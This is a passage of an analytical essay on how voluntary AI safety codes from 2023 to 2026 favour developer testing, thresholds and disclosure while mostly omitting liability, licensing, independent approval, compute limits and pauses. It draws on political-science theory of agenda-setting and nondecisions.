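# How industry-shaped AI codes set the policy agenda, and the options they leave out

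## The codes, the missing options and the question they raise

Since July 2023, governments and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have produced a series of non-binding commitments, codes of conduct, declarations and accords on how those companies should behave. Most of these texts focus on developers testing their own models for dangerous abilities, setting in advance the level of risk at which extra precautions begin, and publishing some of what they learn. Legal liability for damage, licences for companies, official approval of individual models, ceilings on computing power and halts to development are mostly absent or appear in weakened form. Much of what the texts contain matches what companies already did, or came out of talks in which they took part. Whether that explains the omissions is disputed.

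### Reporting a test and stopping a release

People have long argued about how developers should report their tests. In 2023, one of the eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House was to report publicly what their models could do, where they fell short and how they performed in safety evaluations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises, because it may have done the work without publishing anything about it. The researchers had to devise their own criteria because the commitments did not specify how to decide whether a company had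 done enough. Their proposed remedies include more precise wording and a public progress report after six months.

A similar argument followed OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the reviewer objected that two of the proposal's most important requirements, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits, depend on prerequisites that OpenAI did not state.

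Another dispute is whether anyone outside the company may stop a release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It lets developers choose whether to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days of testing before release. The order does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the clause quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Officials finalised the testing framework in August, but the White House had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

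Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want a binding review. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill they introduced on 10 November would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before first release. Developers could generally deploy the models only after acting on the agency's recommendations. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

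Washington has already stopped two models. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed his order, Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. According to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), the company did not believe the government's security concern warranted the step.

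Winning the argument about reporting changes what a company writes down, while winning the argument about stopping a release changes who makes that decision. The drafting of Trump's order involved a bit of both. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reported that in May one draft allowed up to 90 days of government review, though some companies preferred something nearer 14. The final figure was 30. The number mattered to companies with a launch date, but under any of these figures they could stay out of the scheme and release their models anyway. Haggling over the days is influence over the text. Influence over the menu, the set of policy instruments that decision-makers treat as available, would mean deciding whether binding review was an option at all.

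This episode does not prove that companies eliminated the option of binding review, since several factors could have narrowed the options at once. OpenAI and Anthropic were talking to the White House about the order, but in its own paper that June, OpenAI called for mandatory pre-release testing, which is less than a power to refuse consent but more than Trump's order contains. Trump said he postponed the signing because America was ahead of China and the order might have been "a blocker". According to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026), some officials had wanted early access to new models without any power to block their sale.

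Framing is one of those reasons, because the way a problem is defined makes some remedies look natural and others irrelevant. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), signed by heads of government and company chiefs, describes their ambition as laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption". If the problem is safe adoption, shared test methods and comparable results are an obvious response, and a halt to development hardly addresses it. People who start by asking whether a given system should be built at all will consider different remedies.

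### What a code is

A code is a non-statutory text on what AI developers should do, such as a code of conduct, a set of commitments or a declaration. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law once they have accepted it. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they agree to it, and regulators and courts enforce it. A technical standard is narrower. A standards body specifies how to measure or build something, down to procedures and units, and the specification has legal force only where a law or contract requires it. Codes lack the legal force of treaties and statutes, are usually less precise than technical standards, and depend on signatories to keep their word.

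A company that breaks a commitment therefore risks little more than embarrassment. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary measures carry no penalties, so a company can stay out, sign and do nothing, or comply in part in ways nobody can check. They also see advantages, because companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment and one text can serve countries with different legal systems. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, was harsher about the Paris declaration. He said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had "nothing against anything in the statement" but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up.

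The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a partial exception. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the duties behind it are set by law in the EU's AI Act, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply.

Codes can also turn into law. In 2023 the companies promised the White House to keep to their commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the executives who signed Trump's accord in September 2026 accepted that codifying its measures may eventually make sense, though the accord itself creates no new regulatory requirements. If a code omits an instrument, the first draft of a statute may therefore omit it too, so the choice of instruments matters more than the codes' voluntary status suggests.

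An industry-shaped code is one that its drafters based on companies' existing practices or wrote with companies' involvement, though companies need not have written every word. In a small example from the Paris declaration, developers promised to support outside evaluation of their models "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

The main texts, in order:

- July 2023: Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House; nine more companies had joined by July 2024.
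- September 2023: Canada launched a voluntary code of conduct on advanced generative AI.
- October 2023: The G7 governments issued an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- November 2023: Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
- May 2024: Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit in Seoul.
- July 2025: The European Commission published the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI.
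- February 2026: Companies announced a further set of voluntary commitments at the summit in New Delhi.
- 2 June 2026: Trump ordered federal agencies to set up voluntary pre-release testing.
- 21 September 2026: The leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".
- 29 September 2026: Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
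- 9 November 2026: Heads of government and company chiefs signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security.

The signatories differ from text to text. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 political leaders behind the September call, with the United States, China, Britain and France missing. Britain and France did sign in Paris seven weeks later. The American and Chinese governments did not, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, although both companies had signed Trump's accord. Accounts of the Paris signatories also differ. The Dutch government named nine states and nine companies, while BetaKit's account of the Canadian announcement lists six states and ten companies.

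### Three instruments that the codes centre on

A developer-run evaluation is a test of a model's dangerous abilities or safeguards that its own developer designs, runs or commissions. The developer decides what to test, usually before release, and whether the result is good enough. Hiring an outside firm does not change this if the developer picks the firm and still judges the result. A company that skips a test it promised in a code faces criticism but no sanction.

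A threshold is a level of capability, risk or computing power at which stated duties begin. A developer may set its own, or a legislature may write one into law. For example, a company may commit to tightening security if its model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Either way, the threshold is set in advance, and crossing it is a breach only if the developer then fails to carry out those duties. A company that sets its own threshold usually also judges whether its model has crossed it.

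Disclosure means telling the public or a government what a model can do, what testing showed or what went wrong. The developer writes the report, typically at release or after an incident. Leaving something out has few consequences for the developer under a code, whereas a statute can impose fines for a false or missing report.

### Five that they mostly omit

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. After the damage, a court decides whether the developer must pay, and a developer that ignores the judgment faces enforcement against its assets. The prospect of paying should make developers careful. An advantage of liability is that no official has to understand the model in advance, but a court can do little for victims when the harm exceeds the company's assets. In Paris, policymakers recognised a need for legal frameworks to clarify responsibility for "large-scale damages",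 but nobody there committed to paying for them.

Licensing requires a company to get a public authority's permission before starting an activity, such as training very large models. The authority can assess the whole company, including its security and its record. Operating without a licence is an offence, and a company that breaks its licence conditions can lose its permission.

Independent approval is given model by model. Nobody may train, use or release a model until a body outside the company consents, and doing so without consent is itself a breach. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill comes close to this. It would give the NSA 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30 more, but the developer could deploy without approval if the government didn't finish in time.

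A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 combines licensing with approval, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and each such model would need approval before deployment. Certain people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, roughly a system that outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks.

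A compute limit is a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model. A legislature or a group of states sets it in advance, and exceeding it is a breach regardless of what the model can do. This differs from a threshold that uses computing power to decide which models face extra rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer takes on extra duties but can continue, whereas a limit at the same number would require the training run to stop.

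A pause halts some class of AI development for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. A legislature or a group of states can impose one before or during development and punish anyone who continues, and a company can pause its own work. Sanders and Casar propose a law that would temporarily stop work on certain advanced models. The Paris declaration also lists "pauses" among the fail-safe mechanisms that developers promised to maintain for operations within their own control, but that promise does not commit them to letting anyone else impose a pause.

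The US Congress is considering several of these instruments, although they rarely appear in the codes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, create a power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, and cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lawmakers are evidently aware of the missing options, but it is less clear why the codes that companies sign so rarely include them.

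### Two accusations of capture

Critics often answer with the phrase "regulatory capture". *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad policies that companies did not influence and good policies that they successfully lobbied for.

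People who talk about AI use "regulatory capture" for two nearly opposite things. In the older sense, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, capture produces rules too strict for newcomers, because established firms back costly requirements, such as licences, that they can afford and start-ups cannot. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, meant this in October 2025 when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". OpenAI's call for mandatory testing raises the same suspicion. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes the call to both safety concerns and business interests, since such reviews favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

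In the other sense, capture produces rules too weak to serve the public, or no rules. Most of the policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 worried about this kind of capture. Examples from the interviews included industry's effort to raise the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced, and limiting regulation to self-regulation. The second criticism could easily apply to the White House accord, whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, condensed to "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

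Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, more often than any other channel. This reflects what informed outsiders believed at the time. The researchers approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American policy.

Licensing shows why the accusation alone proves little. Companies are accused of shutting out rivals when they ask for licences and of escaping oversight when they fight them. Either charge could be true, but judging it requires knowing whether licences would benefit the public, which a record of who lobbied for what does not show.

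## Why control of the options can matter more than control of the wording

Lobbying records show who pushed for which rule, but reveal much less about how those rules, and no others, came up for discussion. Political scientists have argued since about 1960 over how much power lies in that earlier step. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave the argument its best-known form in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), where he called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Any large society has more conflicts than its politics can handle at once, so some crowd out others. Whoever defines a conflict also partly determines who sides with whom. Schattschneider used the phrase "mobilization of bias" to describe how institutions make some conflicts easy to raise and others hard.

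### Visible decisions and blocked demands

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied power through public decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on matters such as redevelopment and schools. He treated power as A's ability to make B do something that B would not otherwise do. Money, knowledge and access to officials were unequally spread in the city, but he found no single elite that won on every issue. An advantage of his method is that other researchers can check who got their way, because a public decision has supporters, opponents and an outcome.

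It also has a gap, because a study of decisions starts with the questions that reached a decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) objected that many investigators had overlooked how people limit decision-making to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They said a nondecision-making situation exists when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations or force, alone or together, keep a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision.

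A nondecision differs from a refusal because the demand never reaches a debate or a vote. If a parliament debates a licensing bill and votes it down, it has made a decision, which Dahl's method can analyze.

Bachrach and Baratz took an example from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small American town that they called Springdale. The town's school administrators had serious grievances but kept them to themselves. They knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled its business by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals, so they concluded that the leaders could block them and probably would. Nobody had ruled against the administrators, and a researcher who read only the record of the town's votes would have found no dispute about the schools.

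Silence can also mean agreement, so Bachrach and Baratz distinguished power from authority. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt, and he does. The sentry exercised power if the man halted because he feared the gun, but had authority if the man was a trained soldier who believed in obeying sentries and would have halted regardless of the gun. For Bachrach and Baratz, power requires a conflict of values or aims, and compliance out of fear of a sanction. They reserved "influence" for cases in which one person changes another's course of action without such a threat.

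The same behaviour can therefore have several causes. They illustrated this with a hypothetical Southern town that obeys a court's desegregation order. Its officials fear contempt charges and its businessmen fear a boycott. Some moderates accept the court's reasoning, while others reject it but respect the procedure. Others follow people they look up to, and many residents conform without being much aware of it. Likewise, a published code that leaves out licensing would look the same whether the government feared that developers would refuse to sign or had heard the arguments and concluded that licensing was a bad idea.

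A long record of success can also make a company look more powerful than it is. Bachrach and Baratz borrowed the political scientist Carl Friedrich's point that if a president sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass, his perfect record doesn't show that he has power over Congress. Similarly, a company that gets every clause it asks for may have asked only for what officials already wanted.

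Steven Lukes, a British social theorist, thought that power could work even earlier. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that people can shape what others want, so that no grievance forms and there is nothing to block. An official who has spent years in meetings where "safety" means testing may never think of a compute limit. It is hard to prove that this is an effect of power. Lukes relied on the idea that people have real interests, which can differ from the wishes they express, and an investigator who claims to know an official's interests better than the official does needs a strong justification. The investigator would also need evidence that somebody produced the official's narrow outlook and that the official would otherwise have wanted something else.

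### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled how much control over the options is worth in a simple case. They had in mind American local services such as schools. An official, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget, and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, a fallback applies, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The law usually fixes the fallback, and the setter cannot change it.

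The setter in the model knows every voter's preferences and wants to spend as much as possible, so the setter proposes the largest budget that at least half the voters like at least as much as the fallback. If two candidates were competing for office, each would do best by offering the budget that the median voter likes most. The median voter cannot vote for that budget here because the setter's proposal is the only one on the ballot.

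Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that a worse fallback makes the setter stronger. They proved that, when the fallback lies below the median voter's preferred budget and the same tax rules apply to both, lowering the fallback can raise the budget that voters approve but never reduce it. In their example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. Voters will compare any new bridge with the one they have, so the more decrepit the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement they will accept. But in an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the best size for a new bridge, if it is worth building, does not depend on how bad the old one was.

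The same logic carries over to a negotiation about AI. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, and it measures no actual government or company. Let the strictness of a code run from 0 to 10. The fallback is 0, meaning no code and no rules. The government would most like 6 and the developers would most like 2, and each side judges a result by its distance from its own ideal. Write q for the fallback and x for the developers' offer. The government accepts x if

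|x − 6| ≤ |q − 6|.

With q = 0, the right-hand side is 6. An offer of 2 is only 4 away from the government's ideal, so the developers offer 2 and the government accepts. It would have accepted much stricter offers, but the developers have no reason to make them.

Changing the procedure changes the result:

| What the government may do | Fallback | Result | Distance from the government's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
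| Accept or reject the developers' offer | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Amend clauses, but only between 1 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Propose any option, with binding effect | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Propose any option, but developers may refuse to sign | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Accept or reject the developers' offer | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The government gains one point of strictness if it can edit the text, and four if it can propose any option and the result binds the developers as a statute would. But a code is voluntary, so the developers can walk away. They will sign anything up to 4, because 4 is as far from their ideal of 2 as having no code is. (This assumes, as Romer and Rosenthal did, that an indifferent party says yes.) In this example, even when the government controls all the options, a voluntary code ends up two points less strict than a binding one would.

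By signing, the government shows only that it prefers 2 to nothing. It would have signed the same document whether its ideal was 2, 6 or 9. A long list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that they considered and rejected stronger instruments.

### The fallback

In the last row of the table, the government still cannot propose or amend and can only say yes or no. It gets 4 because a law, or a credible threat of one, has raised its fallback to 4, so accepting an offer of 2 would leave it worse off than saying no.

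Romer and Rosenthal noted that, counterintuitively, a large majority of voters in the model may be better off if the setter can levy some tax without their approval than if it needs their approval for every dollar. That tax pays for a basic service, so the setter can no longer threaten voters with losing it. Similarly, a government that already has a mediocre law can do better than one that has no law but an unlimited right to refuse proposals.

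Romer and Rosenthal saw a way to test the idea in Oregon, where a school district could levy a certain amount each year without a vote. The limit was a base figure tied to the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6% a year. In 1978, a district with a base of $10,000 could raise about $371,000 without a vote, while a district with a base of zero could raise nothing. If setters have the power described in the model, districts with small bases should end up with larger budgets than otherwise similar districts with large bases. The base should make no difference if voters' preferences alone decide the budget. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing the statistical test when they published the 1978 paper, so it gives the prediction but no result.

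A fallback can also be so strict that the government would hate to carry it out, which makes it a weak threat. Suppose that failing to agree on a code triggered a ban on all advanced models, with a strictness of 10. The government's ideal of 6 is as far from 10 as from 2, so the developers could again offer 2 and have it accepted. Romer and Rosenthal made a similar criticism of "zero-base budgeting", a reform then before Congress under which programmes would have to justify their whole budget every five years. Its supporters hoped to cut waste, but most members of Congress would never let a programme such as national defence drop to zero, so an agency that controlled the proposal could use that prospect to get more money.

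In this example, a government has the most bargaining power when the fallback is 6, exactly what it wants, and loses power as the fallback moves away in either direction. Companies therefore have a reason to care about laws outside the negotiation. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter has to take the fallback as given, but a company can lobby against a statute or for preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. If the lobbying succeeds, the fallback drops and it becomes easier to get a weak code accepted without changing its wording.

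### When drafting is enough

The advantage of controlling the options depends on how far amendments can go. If the government could make binding amendments anywhere up to 6, it would reach its ideal by drafting alone, and controlling the options would add nothing. The figure of 3 in the table results entirely from the assumption that amendments can go no further. An analyst would need to know how far the negotiators could change the text before concluding that a negotiation over wording mattered little.

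Rival proposals also matter. Romer and Rosenthal compared the setter to a monopolist and pointed out that people who want smaller budgets have an incentive to organise and propose an alternative, though doing so may be expensive. They left open whether competition to be the setter would move the result all the way to the median voter's ideal or leave the setter some advantage. Their model also covers a single vote, with no bargaining between voters and no uncertainty about what anyone wants. A government that expects to negotiate again next year may turn down a poor offer to get a better one later, which the model rules out.

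"The government" also stands for more than one voter. The bridge example has three voters, and the one whose consent the highway department needs changes several times as the old bridge improves. An international code may have twenty governments behind it. Which government limits how strict the text can be would depend on what each expects to happen without a code, so it need not be the one whose views are in the middle.

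A controlled agenda also has an advantage. Romer and Rosenthal showed that open competition between proposals can go on indefinitely, because a majority may prefer some alternative to every option, whereas an agenda setter always produces a decision. Governments that want some code this year may accept a narrow list of options for that reason, even if no company has asked them to.

### Who decides

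A government might care about who judges whether a model is safe enough to release, as well as how strict the rules are. Negotiators can make a testing clause stricter by covering more dangers, requiring more hours of testing or setting a lower threshold for extra precautions, but the developer still reads the results and decides. The haggling over the number of review days that preceded Trump's June 2026 order was likewise about strictness.

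Suppose the government still wants a strictness of 6 but counts any rule as 3 points worse when the developer is the judge. A testing clause with a strictness of exactly 6, judged by the developer, then falls 3 points short of what the government wants, and tightening it further can't help. A rule with a strictness of 4, applied by an outside body that can refuse consent, falls only 2 points short, so the government would prefer it even though it is laxer.

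That preference depends on the 3 points the government assigns to who decides. If it assigned only 1, it would take the stricter clause and leave the developer in charge. People who think developers are honest and know their models best will choose a small number, and people who think commercial pressure distorts a company's judgement will choose a large one. They can agree on every detail of how to test a model and still disagree about the value of independent approval.

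Somebody could add a sentence to the testing clause saying that no model may be released without a regulator's consent. That would make it an approval clause, and whether negotiators may add it depends on their mandate. The line between wording and options separates the changes that participants may propose from those that someone will rule out of order.

### Changing the order of the votes

Plott and Levine's *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew partly out of their membership in a large flying club. The club had to choose its aircraft at one meeting, by majority vote. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members had strong, conflicting opinions about these. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

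A hypothetical club of five members shows how an agenda can affect a decision. Two members want all small planes and two want all large planes, and all four have a mixed fleet as their second choice. The fifth wants a mixed fleet and prefers small planes to large ones. In a head-to-head vote, a mixed fleet would beat either alternative by three votes to two.

Suppose the chair first asks whether the fleet should be mixed or all of one kind, and members back the side that contains their favourite. "All of one kind" wins by four votes to one, and small planes then beat large ones by three to two. If the chair instead starts by asking whether to have any large planes, three members say yes, and the mixed fleet then beats the all-large fleet by three to two. The result changes from all small to mixed, although the members and their preferences are the same and every option is on the list in both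 meetings.

Plott and Levine tested this kind of influence in laboratory experiments. Their committees used agendas that eliminated options in sequence, and the agenda affected the final choice. They concluded that, within some range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda. They did not know how wide that range was or exactly why the influence worked.

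Conversation among members probably limits the agenda's influence. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), a book chapter on the same line of experiments, reports that the earlier results leave "little doubt" that an agenda can be a major factor in a committee's choice, and that this was clearly true in experiments that severely restricted talk among members. In the club of five, a short conversation could undo the chair's plan if it helped the two members who want large planes realise that "all of one kind" will lead to small planes, their last choice. They could then vote for a mixed fleet at the start and get their second choice.

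Diplomats and company lawyers talk for months, so they are harder to steer than strangers in a laboratory. The experiments also dealt with the order in which a committee considers options that are all available, so they only indirectly support the claim about options missing from the list. However, a missing option is harder to rescue through discussion, because its supporters need a way to propose it as well as a plan for voting.

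### Gary and East Chicago

The best-known attempt to study a missing issue in the real world is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago adopted air-pollution controls in 1949, and Gary did so in 1962. Gary depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, which had founded the city, while East Chicago had several steel companies.

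Crenson argued that U.S. Steel's reputation for power helped keep air pollution off Gary's agenda for years, with little visible action by the company. Nobody was pressing hard for an ordinance, so the company's executives did not have to fight one. When campaigners approached them, they tended to be sympathetic but noncommittal, which gave the campaigners no opponent to rally against. Someone studying Gary's recorded decisions in the 1950s would have found U.S. Steel almost absent from the politics of air pollution, and might have concluded that it had no power over the subject.

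Raymond Wolfinger and Nelson Polsby, political scientists who had studied under Dahl, rejected this way of looking for power. Countless things fail to happen in any city, so a researcher must choose which one to explain, and that choice may reflect little more than what the researcher thinks should have happened. Even in a well-chosen case, people may be silent because they are afraid, content or thinking about other things, and a researcher can't tell which from a blank record.

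Bachrach and Baratz anticipated part of this objection in 1963. They granted that a nondecision is invisible, but argued that the process behind it can be studied, because an investigator can observe both the grievance and the values, rules and habits that stand in its way. Their evidence from Springdale was of this kind, since Vidich and Bensman had found out what the school administrators wanted and why they kept quiet.

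Crenson's comparison answers another part. East Chicago did pass an ordinance, which shows that an Indiana steel city could control pollution at the time. Gary's delay therefore needs explaining, even without assuming that all cities ought to clean their air. It is harder to be sure that U.S. Steel's reputation caused the delay. Gary also had a stronger party organisation, and workers who relied on one employer might have knowingly accepted smoke to keep their jobs. Two cities are too few to separate these causes. Crenson also used interviews with leaders in 51 American cities, and found that air pollution was less likely to be an issue where industry had a reputation for power. That makes coincidence less plausible, though a survey of this kind cannot show who kept the issue off the agenda in any particular city.

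Another criticism came from Geoffrey Debnam, who argued in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that Bachrach and Baratz failed to distinguish nondecisions that someone brings about by covert control from those that result from a general mobilization of bias. He also thought their approach did not help empirical research. The distinction matters a great deal for accusations against companies. If a lobbyist persuades a chair to strike an item from the agenda, a document or a witness might reveal it. But if the item is missing because everyone in the room has the same training and idea of what is realistic, there may be no culprit.

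Bachrach and Baratz defended themselves in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975). Their book *Power and Poverty* (1970) had already given critics a firmer definition of a nondecision, as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. This gives researchers an act to look for. They also accepted that if nobody has a grievance, open or hidden, the researcher must presume that people agree with the way things are. The narrower definition fits Gary less well, since U.S. Steel may have prevailed there without doing anything.

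### Three signs of a nondecision

Their critics' objections suggest that a convincing case would need to show an active demand, a way for that demand to reach a decision, and a block that can be traced. None of the works above sets these out as a formal test.

A demand is live if identifiable people wanted the option at the time and described it specifically enough for someone to act on it. A written proposal for a licensing regime would count, as would a complaint that officials shared in private and later described to an interviewer, but an idea that a historian finds attractive twenty years later would not. This requirement addresses Wolfinger and Polsby's worry that researchers can pick any non-event they like.

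There must also have been a body with the authority to adopt the option, and a person who wanted it must have had a way to propose it to that body. A summit that can issue only voluntary declarations cannot create a criminal offence, so the absence of criminal penalties from its text shows little about who influenced the drafting. In such a case, it is more useful to ask who decided that the summit would produce only a declaration, and whether anyone with the power to choose a treaty heard a request for one.

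The block is usually the hardest part to find. It might be a mandate that excludes binding measures, a chair's ruling that a proposal is out of scope, or a paragraph that disappears between drafts before the members discuss it. Tracing it means establishing who acted, when and, if possible, why. If the members debated the proposal and voted against it, they made an ordinary decision. If its supporters withdrew it because someone persuaded them on the merits, that is influence or authority in Bachrach and Baratz's terms, not a nondecision, even if a company did the persuading.

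Finding all three signs does not show who was responsible for blocking a proposal. A finance ministry may reject it because it would be expensive, and a diplomat may do so because another state would leave the talks. Companies might welcome either decision without having caused it, so applying the signs to AI codes also requires evidence linking companies to the block.

The signs will also miss some real cases. Springdale's administrators never submitted a demand, so nobody had to turn one down. Where people censor themselves this thoroughly, a search through drafts and minutes will find nothing, and the only evidence may be what they are willing to tell an interviewer.

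## What the codes ask for and what they omit

To look for blocked demands in AI policy, one first needs a list of what the codes omit. The table below compares six texts on the eight instruments defined earlier, from developer-run evaluation to pauses. It includes the EU code, although a statute backs that code. It excludes the commitments companies announced in New Delhi in February 2026, because these concern sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, not the dangers of the strongest models.

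### The coding rule

Each cell has one of four marks:

- **Required:** a company that never used the instrument would break its word.
- **Developer:** the text provides for the instrument, but the company judges whether the occasion for it has arisen, so it could keep its word and never use it.
- **Government:** the text names the instrument as a task for public authorities.
- **Absent:** none of the above.

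"Required" therefore means only that companies promised something or that governments asked them for it, not that anyone can enforce it. "Should" counts as a requirement because the G7 code uses it almost throughout and would otherwise have no requirements. A general call for new laws doesn't get a "Government" mark unless the text also names the instrument.

A threshold in a safety policy usually means a level of capability at which a company takes extra precautions, so a clause about which models a text covers does not count as one. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. Strictly speaking, that is a level of capability at which duties begin, but companies did not have to name any further level at which they would take extra precautions.

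| Text | Developer-run evaluation | Threshold | Disclosure | Liability | Licensing | Independent approval | Compute limit | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Required | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| G7 Hiroshima code (October 2023) | Required | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Developer |
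| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Developer |
| EU code (July 2025) | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Developer |
| White House Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Required | Absent | Required | Government | Absent | Absent | Absent | Developer |

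The last five instruments are never marked "Required", and 25 of their 30 cells are marked "Absent". Four of the other five cells refer to halts that developers may decide on for themselves, and the fifth refers to a remark in the Paris text about responsibility for damage.

The codes differ more in the first three columns than general descriptions of them suggest. All six texts require evaluation and five require disclosure, but only the Seoul and EU texts require companies to set thresholds. The two texts from 2026 include no thresholds, although five of the six companies behind the Joint Commitment had already promised in Seoul to set their own.

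### Shared wording

The six rows reflect related decisions. When the White House announced its commitments in July 2023, it also said it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. Three months later the G7 governments issued one, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Eight of its eleven actions roughly match the eight White House commitments. The other three concern risk-management policies, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

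The two texts also share some wording. Both ask testers to consider a model's "capacity to control physical systems" and its ability to copy itself. Both caution that abilities useful for cyberattacks "could also have useful defensive applications".

In one paragraph of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies affirm their commitment to current best practices. In the copy kept by AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, that paragraph lists all eight White House commitments in their original order, from testing by simulated attack ("red-teaming") to using AI on the world's greatest challenges. The signatories in Paris named the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork for their own text.

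An omission could therefore pass from one text to the next without anyone reconsidering it. If the drafters in Seoul started from the 2023 list, they would have copied its omission of licensing as well as its promise to watermark AI-generated images. Six blanks in the licensing column are weaker evidence than six separate decisions to consider licences and leave them out would be.

Drafters did add provisions over time. The Seoul text added thresholds and a promise to stop. The Joint Commitment added auditors and a board committee, and the Paris text added shutdown mechanisms, a plan for sharing warnings about serious incidents, and a promise by governments to provide safe channels for whistleblowers. Most of these additions left the decision to release a model with the company.

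### Seoul's promise to stop

The cell for pauses in the Seoul row is the hardest to mark. Sixteen companies initially signed the commitments, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page of the same title. They promised that in extreme cases they would agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The UK government repeated this in its press release. Taken on its own, the promise is a requirement, and it is more demanding than any promise to run tests or publish reports.

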